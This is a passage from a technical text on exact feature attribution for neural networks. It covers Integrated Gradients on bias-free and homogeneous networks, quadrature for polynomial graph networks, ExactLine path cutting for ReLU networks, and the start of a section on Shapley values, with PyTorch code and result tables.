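Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. At inference it uses fixed values $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ saved from training, and computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is a linear layer with a bias. Convolutions followed by batch normalisation often have no bias of their own, because $\beta$ makes it redundant, so a search for biases in the convolutions can come up empty although the network is not homogeneous. Setting $\beta$ to zero isn't enough either, because $\mu$ also contributes a constant. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed both and kept the scaling.

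During training, the variance is computed from the current batch and grows with the input, so even this reduced layer is homogeneous of degree 0. Any test of homogeneity therefore has to run in inference mode, where the statistics are frozen.

Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the current input at inference too, so its output does not change when the input is scaled. If a network normalises its input first, the later layers receive the same values at any scale, so the whole network has degree 0 even if those layers contain biases, GELU or attention.

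If a function is homogeneous of degree 0, Euler's equation implies that its Input×Gradient attributions sum to zero. For example, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1/\lVert x \rVert$ outputs 0.6 at (3, 4), where $\lVert x \rVert = 5$. The gradient there is (0.128, −0.096), so Input×Gradient gives (0.384, −0.384), which sums to 0 instead of 0.6.

More gradient evaluations do not rescue this case. The function is undefined at zero, and real layers avoid the problem by adding $\varepsilon$ under the root. With $F = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \varepsilon}$ the integral has a value, which for small $\varepsilon$ is very nearly

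$$\mathrm{IG}(3, 4) \approx (0.216 + 0.384\,A,\;\; 0.384 - 0.384\,A), \qquad A = \ln\frac{10}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ this is (3.31, −2.71), and for $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ it is (6.41, −5.81). Both pairs add up to 0.6, as completeness requires. The output jumps from 0 to almost 0.6 right next to the baseline, and the gradients there are so steep that $\varepsilon$, a constant chosen for numerical safety, determines the attributions. Zero is a poor baseline for a network that normalises its input, regardless of how the integral is computed.

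### Transformers

A transformer represents each token (a piece of text) or image patch as a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them through a skip connection. Whether the network has a degree depends on where the normalisation is applied.

| Layout | Degree in the embeddings |
|---|---|
| Normalisation of the embeddings before the first layer, as in BERT | 0 |
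| Normalisation at the start of each branch, as in most current language models | none |
| Normalisation only after each addition, as in the original transformer | none |
| Normalisation of queries and keys only, ReLU, no biases | 1 |

Many language models have no biases but are still not homogeneous. A layer usually computes $h + U(N(h))$, where $h$ is the vector, $N$ the normalisation and $U$ the attention or feed-forward part. Halving $h$ halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the update becomes twice as large relative to $h$. The layer's output is therefore the sum of a degree-1 term and a degree-0 term, and this would be true even if $U$ contained no softmax or SiLU.

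The BERT layout has degree 0 only in the sum that enters the normalisation, and that sum includes position embeddings. If the features are the word embeddings alone, the position embeddings are constants, and the network has no degree. Vision transformers with pixels as features also have no degree, because they add position embeddings before the first layer.

The last layout in the table passes because the normalised queries and keys do not change with scale, so the attention weights stay the same along the ray and the layer averages values that are linear in the input. In ordinary attention the weights vary, and this variation enters the gradient. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, separates out this variation and discards it, keeping the transformation that the layers apply to the input. Models that normalise queries and keys usually also normalise the vectors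 themselves, so they belong in one of the other rows.

### Training without biases

Deleting a trained network's biases makes it homogeneous but also changes what it computes. Hesse and colleagues therefore trained networks without biases from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how often the correct category was among the network's top five predictions.

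| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The third network is a variant from *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019), which found that residual networks train stably without normalisation layers if their initial weights are rescaled. These networks are less accurate, but Input×Gradient matches IG on them.

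Hesse and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for VGG16. The ResNet, however, made about a fifth more errors, missing 8.9% of the images instead of 7.4%. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss of similar size. With biases, its ResNet-50 put the correct category first on 75.37% of ImageNet images, and without them on 73.82%, averaged over three runs. On three smaller image sets, the difference was at most 0.3 percentage points in either direction.

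Researchers have not settled why biases matter so little for images. Hesse and colleagues suspect that a network without biases learns some kind of averaging that takes their place. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that two-layer networks without biases cannot approximate every function, but finds that they classify standard image sets about as well as networks with biases. With a single feature, however, a ReLU network without biases can only compute a straight line from the origin on each side of zero, so a model that predicts insurance premiums from age would have to double the premium whenever the age doubles.

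Hesse and colleagues also removed the biases from a network that predicts survival from a medical survey, with almost no effect. This is weak evidence about tables of measurements in general, because the survey's attributes were one-hot encoded, with a separate entry for each category that is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. If every category of an attribute has an entry, those entries always add up to 1, so the network can use them to create a bias.

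They recommend checking whether the model at hand can do without biases. They also point out that an X-DNN always outputs zero for a zero input, which can be a problem. Keeping the final layer's biases can soften this restriction and does no harm.

If accuracy drops too much without biases, another option is to keep them all and count them as a feature. An extra input $t$, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, multiplies every bias. A ReLU network is then homogeneous of degree 1 in $x$ and $t$ together, so one gradient evaluation gives exact IG attributions for both. In the earlier example with $b = -1$ and an output of 5, the two features receive 6 and 0 and the bias receives −1. These attributions are exact for a path on which the biases grow along with the features. In the original model, the biases stay fixed along the path and the attributions are 14/3 and 1/3.

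Mohan and colleagues studied how much the biases contribute to a ReLU network's output. Near a given input, they write the network as a linear map plus a constant, the "net bias", which equals the output minus the sum of Input×Gradient. In image-denoising networks, the net bias was small at the noise levels seen in training and very large beyond them. Removing the biases made the networks work far outside the training range, which is why most recent work on bias-free networks concerns denoising.

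The most recent example, from *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026), uses ConvNeXt blocks, a modern convolutional design that normally contains GELU, layer normalisation and biases. Markou replaced GELU with leaky ReLU and layer normalisation with a batch normalisation that only divides by a fixed spread, and removed every bias. With 0.82 million parameters, the network matches or beats two older denoisers of similar size, and trails networks with 12 to 32 million parameters by roughly 0.3 to 1.7 decibels of signal-to-noise ratio. Current convolutional blocks can thus be made homogeneous and still train well. But Markou did not train the same network with biases, so how much removing them hurts performance is unknown, and results from a denoiser are weak evidence of how much it would hurt a classifier.

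### Contrast

Multiplying an image by a factor below 1, after preprocessing, reduces its contrast. In an X-DNN all logits shrink by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. Geng and colleagues measured how often ResNet-50 put the correct category first as the contrast of the ImageNet images fell:

| Contrast factor | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.37% | 73.82% |
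| 0.25 | 66.72% | 73.82% |
| 0.1 | 47.27% | 73.82% |
| 0.025 | 3.39% | 73.82% |

Training on images of varying contrast let the ordinary networks roughly match the modified ones down to a contrast factor of 0.01, but not at 0.001. Hesse and colleagues saw the same pattern with AlexNet.

The probabilities do change. If the logits of two classes are 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 98%. At a contrast factor of 0.3, the logits are 1.2 and 0, and the probability falls to 77%.

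Invariance to contrast is useful for photographs, where exposure varies and the object does not, but it is a drawback when the size of the input matters. Suppose a bias-free medical classifier receives measurements as deviations from the average. If one patient's deviations are all twice as large as another's, the classifier must predict the same class for both, although only one may be seriously ill.

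Hesse and colleagues note that the one-pass formula is exact for any network whose logits scale with the contrast, regardless of how the network got this property. It is not enough for the predicted class to stay the same when the contrast changes. A network that normalises each image first meets that condition, but its logits have degree 0, meaning they do not change with contrast.

### Wrapping a network instead of changing its layers

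There is a way to keep attention, layer normalisation and biases and still obtain degree 1. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, normalise the image, run any network $g$ on it, and then undo the normalisation at the output:

$$f(y) = \mathrm{std}(y)\; g\!\left(\frac{y - \mu(y)}{\mathrm{std}(y)}\right) + \mu(y).$$

Here $\mu(y)$ is the mean of all values in the image and $\mathrm{std}(y)$ is their standard deviation. Doubling $y$ doubles both and leaves the input of $g$ unchanged, so every output pixel doubles. Adding a constant $b$ to every value in the image adds $b$ to every output pixel. The function is therefore homogeneous about every uniform image, so one gradient at the input gives exact attributions for black, grey and white baselines. Only the factor $x_i - b$ changes with the baseline.

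The wrapper adds no parameters and no measurable computing time on a graphics card. At the noise level used in training, it lowered the score of the convolutional denoiser DnCNN from 30.50 to 30.43 decibels on one test set, and that of the transformer SwinIR from 29.38 to 29.30 decibels on another. The software adds $10^{-5}$ to the standard deviation, so the scaling is only approximate for nearly uniform images.

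Saied and Fleuret's idea, developed for image restoration, also applies to a classifier that normalises its input. Multiplying all its logits by the length or spread that the normalisation divided out keeps the predicted class the same and gives the logits degree 1. The earlier function $x_1/\lVert x \rVert$ becomes $x_1$, with attributions (3, 0) at the input (3, 4).

By the product rule, these attributions have two parts. The first is the old Input×Gradient multiplied by 5, which gives (1.92, −1.92) and sums to zero. The second is (1.08, 1.92), which divides the output of 3 between the features in proportion to their squares, 9 to 16. The whole total therefore comes from the second part, which credits features for being large, regardless of how the classifier uses them. The two parts combine into a sensible answer in this example. For a real classifier, however, the second part could amount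 to a map of the brightest and darkest pixels, so exactness alone is not a good enough reason to use the method.

### Which output and which baseline

The formula applies to logits and to differences between logits, because a difference of two functions of degree 1 has degree 1. The difference is often the better choice. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", and another adds 3 to "cat" and 1 to "dog". The attributions for the "cat" logit are 5 and 3, even though the first feature does not favour cats over dogs. The attributions for the difference are 0 and 2. Computing these also takes one gradient evaluation, because one can subtract the logits before the backward pass.

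Applying Input×Gradient to the probability fails because the softmax saturates. For an X-DNN with two classes, however, the exact attributions of the probability follow from those of the difference $D$. Along the path, $D$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and its gradient stays constant, so only the average slope of the sigmoid $\sigma$ is missing:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\sigma(D)) = \frac{\sigma(D(x)) - \tfrac12}{D(x)}\; x_i\,\partial_i D(x).$$

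At $D = 4$, the probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.982. The formula distributes all 0.482 of this increase, while Input×Gradient on the probability distributes only 0.071. As in logistic regression, the features' shares do not change, so using the probability does not affect their ranking. With more than two classes, each logit needs its own weight, which is the average slope of the softmax with respect to that logit along the path. Computing these weights requires no further pass through the network, and a single backward pass from the weighted sum of logits gives the attributions.

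Common ImageNet preprocessing subtracts one average per colour channel, so the zero baseline is a uniform picture close to grey. Pixels of exactly this colour get zero attribution, which is a problem when the object itself is grey, such as an elephant. For one-hot data, every category that does not apply also gets zero attribution, so the absence of a disease can never appear as a reason for a good prognosis.

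In return, the baseline is neutral by construction. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the output is near zero, and an X-DNN's output at its baseline is exactly zero for every class. All classes therefore have the same probability there, whereas Geng and colleagues found that standard networks give particular classes much higher probability on the zero image. Using another baseline requires training the network on inputs with that baseline subtracted.

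### A numerical test

A constant is easy to overlook in a large model, so it makes sense to test the finished network as well. The following PyTorch code tests the logit of class `c`, where `x` is a batch containing one preprocessed input.

```python
model = model.double().eval()    # fixed statistics, dropout off
x = x.detach().double().requires_grad_()

def F(v):
    return model(v)[0, c]

f0, fx = F(torch.zeros_like(x)), F(x)
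grad, = torch.autograd.grad(fx, x)

for a in (0.01, 0.5, 2.0):
    print(a, ((F(a * x) - f0) / (fx - f0)).item())

print("degree:", ((x * grad).sum() / (fx - f0)).item())
```

For degree 1 the loop prints 0.01, 0.5 and 2, and for degree 2 it prints 0.0001, 0.25 and 4. The last line checks completeness and, by Euler's equation, prints the degree $k$. The code subtracts the output at zero so that a harmless constant in the final layer does not cause a failure. If the network normalises its input, the output at zero is a special case, and the comparison should use the raw outputs, which are all equal for degree 0.

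The scaling has to come after preprocessing. Halving the raw pixel values and then subtracting the average does not halve the network's input, so even an X-DNN would fail the check. The input's logit should also differ clearly from the logit at zero, or the code will divide by a number close to zero.

Computers multiply by powers of two without rounding. Markou measured an error of exactly 0 for powers of two from ¼ to 8, and below 0.0001 for other factors such as 0.3 and 3.7. A single layer normalisation raised the error to about 0.9, so rounding is unlikely to be confused with a real failure.

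Scaling the input by a factor close to 1 is not a useful test of homogeneity. *Net2Net* (2025) scales images by 1.001 to test a bias-free denoiser and reports a mean squared error of 0.000004 between the two sides of the homogeneity condition. A function that always produced the same image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, would have a lower error, at most 0.000001, even though it is homogeneous of degree 0 rather than 1.

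Small scaling factors give the most sensitive test. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that multiplying the input of a ReLU network by $c$ is equivalent to dividing all biases by $c$ and multiplying the output by $c$. The biases therefore have more relative effect when $c$ is small. The example network with $b = -1$ outputs 59 at (20, 10) and 119 at twice that input, which is within 1% of the 118 expected for degree 1. At a hundredth of (20, 10), it outputs 0.3 instead of 0.59.

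## Exact attributions from a fixed number of gradient evaluations

If a model is not homogeneous, the gradient at the input does not determine the gradient on the rest of the path. For two large classes of models, a finite number of gradient evaluations still gives the exact average gradient along the path. In a polynomial model, the gradient along the path is a polynomial in $\alpha$, so evaluating it at a few well-chosen points gives the exact average. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only where a ReLU switches, so one evaluation between each pair of neighbouring switches is enough.

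### Averaging a polynomial exactly

A quadrature rule estimates an integral as a weighted sum of the function's values at certain points. The usual approximation of IG uses evenly spaced points with equal weights. Gauss–Legendre quadrature instead chooses the points and weights so that $m$ points give the exact integral of every polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$.

With $m = 1$, the point is the middle of the interval and the rule is exact for straight lines. This is the midpoint formula for quadratic models, whose gradients have degree 1. With $m = 2$, the rule on the interval from 0 to 1 is

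$$\int_0^1 p(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac12\, p\Big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}\Big) + \tfrac12\, p\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}\Big) \quad \text{for degree} \le 3,$$

so the points are at about 0.211 and 0.789.

A count makes the number $2m - 1$ plausible. There are $m$ points and $m$ weights to choose, and a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ has $2m$ coefficients. The proof takes a polynomial $P$ of degree $m$ whose product with every polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero over the interval. This is the Legendre polynomial, shifted to the interval from 0 to 1, and it has $m$ different roots there. Use these roots as the points $\alpha_k$, and choose the weights $w_k$ so that the rule is exact up to degree $m - 1$, which is possible for any $m$ different points. Now divide a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $2m - 1$ by $P$. This gives $p = qP + r$, where $q$ and $r$ have degree at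 most $m - 1$, and therefore

$$\int_0^1 p\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 qP\, d\alpha + \int_0^1 r\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 r\, d\alpha = \sum_{k=1}^m w_k\, r(\alpha_k) = \sum_{k=1}^m w_k\, p(\alpha_k).$$

The integral of $qP$ is zero because $q$ has a lower degree than $P$. The last step holds because $P$ is zero at every $\alpha_k$, so $p$ and $r$ have the same values there. No rule with $m$ points can be exact for all polynomials of degree $2m$, because the square of $(\alpha - \alpha_1)\cdots(\alpha - \alpha_m)$ has that degree and is zero at all $m$ points, but its integral is positive.

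If a model $F$ is a polynomial of degree $D$ in its features, its partial derivatives have degree at most $D - 1$. Moving along a straight line does not raise the degree, so for any baseline

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \partial_i F\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big), \qquad m = \lceil D/2 \rceil .$$

For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The gradient at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $(2\alpha^2, \alpha^2)$. At the two Gauss–Legendre points, $\alpha^2$ is 0.045 and 0.622, which average to exactly 1/3 before rounding. The attributions are therefore (2/3, 1/3), which sum to the output of 1. Even with 30 evenly spaced points, the standard formula overstates both attributions by 5%.

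This function is homogeneous of degree 3, so dividing Input×Gradient by 3 gives the same result with a single gradient evaluation. This no longer works if we add $x_1$ to the function, because Input×Gradient is then (3, 1) and the exact attribution is (5/3, 1/3), which are not proportional. Evaluating the gradient at the same two points still gives the exact attribution.

The general formula takes a few lines of Python. `F` is a function that returns a single logit, `x` is the input, and `x0` is the baseline.

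```python
import numpy as np, torch

def polynomial_ig(F, x, x0, degree):
    t, w = np.polynomial.legendre.leggauss((degree + 1) // 2)
    average = torch.zeros_like(x)
    for tk, wk in zip((t + 1) / 2, w / 2):    # from [-1, 1] to [0, 1]
        z = (x0 + (x - x0) * tk).detach().requires_grad_()
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(F(z), z)
        average += grad * wk
    return (x - x0) * average
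```

If the actual degree is lower than the number passed to the function, the result is still exact, but some of the gradient evaluations are unnecessary.

### A graph network made of polynomials

Few trained networks are polynomials, so one has to build them that way. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng and colleagues do this for graph neural networks. These networks take as input a graph whose nodes each have a list of features, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

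Their network, PolyGIN, modifies the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard design. In each block, every node adds up its neighbours' features and its own:

$$a_v = (1 + \epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \text{ next to } v} h_u .$$

A small network then transforms the sum $a_v$. In an ordinary GIN, this small network contains ReLUs and normalisation. PolyGIN replaces both, so the new features of node $v$ are

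$$W_2\,\sigma\big(s \odot W_1 a_v\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = z + \theta \odot z^2 ,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $\theta$ and $s$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The activation $\sigma$ is quadratic. The scaling by $s$ takes the place of normalisation, which would divide by the spread of the data and so would not be polynomial.

Every operation except $\sigma$ is linear and leaves the degree unchanged, while $\sigma$ at most doubles it. The features start at degree 1, so after $L$ blocks the logits have degree at most $2^L$, and $2^{L-1}$ Gauss–Legendre points give exact attributions. Feng and colleagues call the combination of PolyGIN and this procedure APEX. Their networks have four blocks, so the degree is at most 16 and each attribution takes 8 gradient evaluations.

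One gradient would not be enough even with a zero baseline, because PolyGIN has no single degree of homogeneity. Its $\sigma$ adds a linear term to a quadratic one, as a skip connection around a squared ReLU does.

The table compares the accuracy of the two networks, averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Task | GIN | PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | position of a node in an artificial graph | 97.29% | 96.43% |
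| BBBP | whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier | 89.90% | 89.85% |
| BACE | whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme | 83.62% | 84.34% |
| Graph-SST2 | sentiment of a sentence | 90.95% | 90.23% |
| Mutagenicity | whether a molecule causes mutations | 81.78% | 80.98% |

The accuracy losses are below one percentage point, and PolyGIN has only 0.12% to 0.17% more parameters. On BBBP and BACE, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The loss on Graph-SST2 is more than three times that variation, so it is probably real. PolyGIN also trained for longer on three of the datasets, including Mutagenicity, where it took 800 passes through the data instead of 100. The polynomial design may therefore increase training time even where it barely affects accuracy.

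With 8 points, the completeness gap fell to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, as the theory predicts. The standard approximation, the trapezoidal rule and Simpson's rule all use evenly spaced points, and their gaps shrank gradually as points were added. Feng and colleagues also prove that the completeness gap of the standard approximation equals its integration error, summed over all features.

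Exactness had little effect on which nodes ranked as important. Feng and colleagues report that APEX does better than other explanation methods in tests that remove or keep the highest-ranked nodes, but numerical IG scored nearly the same as APEX on the same PolyGIN networks. Numerical IG used 50 points in these tests, so the benefit of APEX over IG is that it needs 8 gradient evaluations instead of 50.

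BA-Shapes gives a rough check on the attributions, because its labels depend on small "houses" of five nodes attached to a random graph. In three examples, the other four nodes of the target's house had positive attributions, while the target node and most nodes of the random graph had attributions near zero. Numerical IG with enough points would produce nearly the same attributions, so these examples support IG on this task but don't show an advantage of exact integration.

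The number of points doubles with every block. Nine blocks need 256 points, which is within the usual range for numerical IG, but ten need 512 and twenty need more than 500,000. Depth also makes the values harder to control. With $\theta = 1$, a value of 10 becomes 110 after one activation, 12,210 after two, and about $2 \times 10^{16}$ after four, unless the matrices in between shrink it. The scaling by $s$ can reduce this growth, but it is fixed after training and does not adapt to an unusually large input. Feng and colleagues say it does not guarantee stability in deep networks, and they keep the number of blocks moderate.

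A quadratic activation can also give the same output for different inputs. With $\theta = 1$, both 0 and −1 become 0. Feng and colleagues show that this cannot happen if every entry of $\theta$ has an absolute value below $1/(2B)$, where $B$ is the largest absolute value of any input to the activation. Under this and some further conditions, PolyGIN can distinguish any two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard test for graph differences, can distinguish. This is also the limit for ordinary networks of this kind.

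The guarantee covers logits and differences between logits, but not probabilities, because the softmax is not a polynomial. It also doesn't cover networks with ReLUs or softmax attention, which are not polynomials either. Feng and colleagues also exclude batch normalisation, but this seems unnecessary for attributions, because at inference it does not raise the network's polynomial degree.

### Cutting the path of a ReLU network into pieces

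For networks with ReLUs, Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a procedure called ExactLine in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. It finds every place where a ReLU switches on the path and works without retraining or changing the network. The steps are:

1. Compute what each unit in the first layer receives at the baseline, $z'$, and at the input, $z$. This value changes at a constant rate along the path, so it crosses zero at most once. If $z'$ and $z$ have opposite signs, the crossing is at $\alpha = z'/(z' - z)$.
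2. Cut the path at all these crossings. Within each piece, the outputs of the first layer change at a constant rate, and so does everything that the second layer receives.
3. Repeat the procedure on each piece for the second layer, and then for every further layer.
4. Compute one gradient at the midpoint of each final piece, and weight it by the length of the piece.

If the final cuts are at $0 = \alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_R = 1$, the exact attribution is

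$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_{r=1}^{R} (\alpha_r - \alpha_{r-1})\; \partial_i F\Big(x' + \tfrac{\alpha_{r-1} + \alpha_r}{2}(x - x')\Big).$$

In the earlier example with two hidden units and $b = -1$, the first unit receives −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so the only cut is at $\alpha = 1/3$. Weighting the gradients on the two pieces, (1, 1) and (3, 0), by their lengths gives the same attribution as before, (14/3, 1/3).

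Unlike the formula for one hidden layer, ExactLine works for deeper networks. Suppose the output $F$ of this example feeds into another ReLU, so that the model is $G = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - 2)$. On the piece from 0 to 1/3, $F - 2$ rises from −2 to −1 and stays negative. On the piece from 1/3 to 1, it rises from −1 to 3 and crosses zero a quarter of the way along, at $\alpha = 1/2$. The gradient of $G$ is zero before this point and (3, 0) after it. Multiplying (3, 0) by the change in input gives (6, 0), and since this gradient applies to half the path, the attribution is (3, 0), which sums to the output of 3.

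It is not enough to look for places where the output bends. Consider

$$H(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac12)$$

on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output is zero along the whole path, but the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1) halfway, so the exact attribution is (½, −½). ExactLine finds this change because it cuts wherever a unit switches.

Convolutions and batch normalisation at inference are linear and add no cuts. For max pooling, the procedure cuts the path wherever a different entry becomes the largest. If a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero, no unit switches between active and inactive along the path, so the path is a single piece and one gradient is enough. With any other baseline, the path through the same network generally has several pieces.

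The software uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding error can shift the cuts slightly. A shifted cut only gives two neighbouring gradients slightly wrong weights, so the attributions change little.

### The number of pieces

In the worst case, a layer with $d$ units cuts every existing piece in $d$ places, so the number of pieces can grow like $d^l$ with $l$ such layers. Three layers of 100 units allow about a million pieces.

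Real networks have far fewer pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random weights and biases, the average number of pieces on a line segment grows in proportion to the total number of units, whatever the depth. The value that a typical unit receives doesn't swing back and forth much along the line, so it crosses zero only a few times, and each unit adds a roughly constant number of cuts. A network with $3n + 4$ units can be constructed to have $2^n$ pieces, but adding a little noise to its weights removes most of them.

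The proof assumes random weights, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted pieces while training networks to recognise handwritten digits. They counted along lines through zero and a training image, each of which contains the IG path from a zero baseline to that image. The number of pieces was close to the number of units at the start of training and stayed within a small factor of it throughout.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used a black baseline to measure three convolutional networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The unit counts in the table come from SRI Lab, the ETH Zurich group that published the networks.

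| Network | Units | Average pieces per path | Pieces per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,852 | 2,583 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 7,144 | 3,579 | 0.50 |
| Large | 62,464 | 14,065 | 0.23 |

These counts fit the theory, since most units never switch along a given path. The lower ratio for the large network may be due to its training. SRI Lab offers only one version of that network for download, and it was trained with DiffAI, which makes predictions robust to small changes in the input. In a separate experiment near test images, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust training reduced the number of pieces by up to a factor of five.

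Each piece requires a gradient evaluation, so an exact attribution for the large network takes about 14,000 evaluations, nearly 50 times the 300 points at the upper end of the usual range.

### How far off the approximations are

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact attributions to measure the error of numerical IG. When they chose the number of points with the completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the numerical attributions still had an average relative error of 25% on the small network, 24% on the medium one and 45% on the large one.

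In the extreme case of the function $H$, the attribution errors cancel completely in the sum. A single gradient gives an attribution of (0, 0) or (1, −1), depending on the point chosen on the path. Both have a completeness gap of zero, although the exact attribution is (½, −½). A small gap on an image with thousands of pixel values is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are accurate.

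Next, they measured how many points it takes to reduce the error to 5%. The left rule uses evenly spaced points that include the baseline but not the input. The trapezoidal rule includes both the baseline and the input, and gives each half the weight of the other points.

| Network | Left rule | Trapezoidal rule | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
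| Large | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur required the error to stay within 5% when they used up to five more points, because sometimes exactly five points gave a very accurate result while four or six gave a poor one. They left out images that needed more than 1,000 points, so the averages understate how many points the hardest images need.

The trapezoidal rule needed 17% to 39% fewer points than the left rule on average, although it did worse on some images in every network. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that the official IG software adopted the trapezoidal rule because of these results.

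An exact attribution takes 28 to 63 times as many gradient evaluations as a trapezoidal approximation with 5% error. The approximation probably needs so few points because most switches change the gradient only slightly, so one gradient can represent dozens of neighbouring pieces. The extra computation is hard to justify for every prediction, unless the network is small or a decision depends on the exact numbers. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact method for smaller networks, where it takes a few seconds at most. For larger networks, they suggest running it on a test set before deployment to learn how many points the approximation needs for the desired accuracy.

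### Larger and newer models

ExactLine becomes impractical for larger image classifiers. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their very large max-pooling layers. Storing the intermediate values at thousands of cuts often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the software processes the path in sections.

SyReNN, the 2021 successor, extends the method from lines to two-dimensional regions but uses the same algorithm for lines. On a desktop processor, it took an average of 0.2 seconds to find the pieces of one path in the small CIFAR-10 network, 1.8 seconds in the medium one and 6.2 seconds in the large one. These times exclude computing the gradients. A version for graphics cards was still only planned in 2021.

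Networks with smooth activation functions have no linear pieces to find, because their gradients change continuously, so faster hardware would not help. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote that nearly all the leading image models supplied with PyTorch were piecewise linear, but *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the networks it tests, two vision transformers use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU. ResNet101 is piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLUs with smooth attention blocks.

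One could replace each GELU with a chain of short line segments and apply ExactLine. The attributions would be exact for the modified network but only approximate for the original. A closer fit would take more computation, because the number of pieces grows on average in proportion to the number of kinks in the activation function, as Hanin and Rolnick show.

Attention adds the softmax, which is difficult to integrate even on its own. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) divides a single attention weight among the components that contribute to the attention scores, using IG on a path that scales all scores up from zero. With only two positions to attend to, the softmax would be a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, and the average-slope formula for logistic regression would be exact. For longer texts, the paper approximates the integral using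 the trapezoidal rule with 64 steps. This is fast because it needs only arithmetic on the scores and no further passes through the model.

No published exact method seems to handle the size and design of current language models. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still described numerical sums as the usual way to compute IG.

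## Exact Shapley values by the same means

The Shapley value compares a model's outputs when some features have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. It needs no gradients, so it also works for decision trees, where IG fails because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The definition requires a huge number of outputs, but an old formula from game theory turns it into an integral much like the one in IG.

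### The definition and its cost

Switch the features from baseline to input one at a time, in random order, and record how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all $n!$ orders. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. Grouping the orders by the set of features that are already on when feature $i$ has its turn gives

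$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this the baseline Shapley value, to distinguish it from versions that replace absent features with averages over the training data. Computing it directly takes one forward pass for each of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features, or about a million passes for 20 features and a billion for 30.

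One of their examples is $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline. The output is 125 with only $x_1$ on, 1 with only $x_2$ on, and 216 with both. Switching on $x_1$ adds 125 if it goes first and 215 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 170, which leaves 46 for $x_2$. IG gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the feature values.

For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the same input, IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_2$, the smaller feature. The Shapley values are one half each, because the output rises only once both features are on. Sundararajan and Najmi report 2.5 and −1.5, but this must be an error, since switching a feature on never lowers the output.

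IG and the Shapley value both satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. IG is the only method that satisfies these axioms and proportionality, and the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies them and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

### Owen's formula

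Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended $v$ from sets to probabilities. Suppose each feature $i$ is on with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The expected output is

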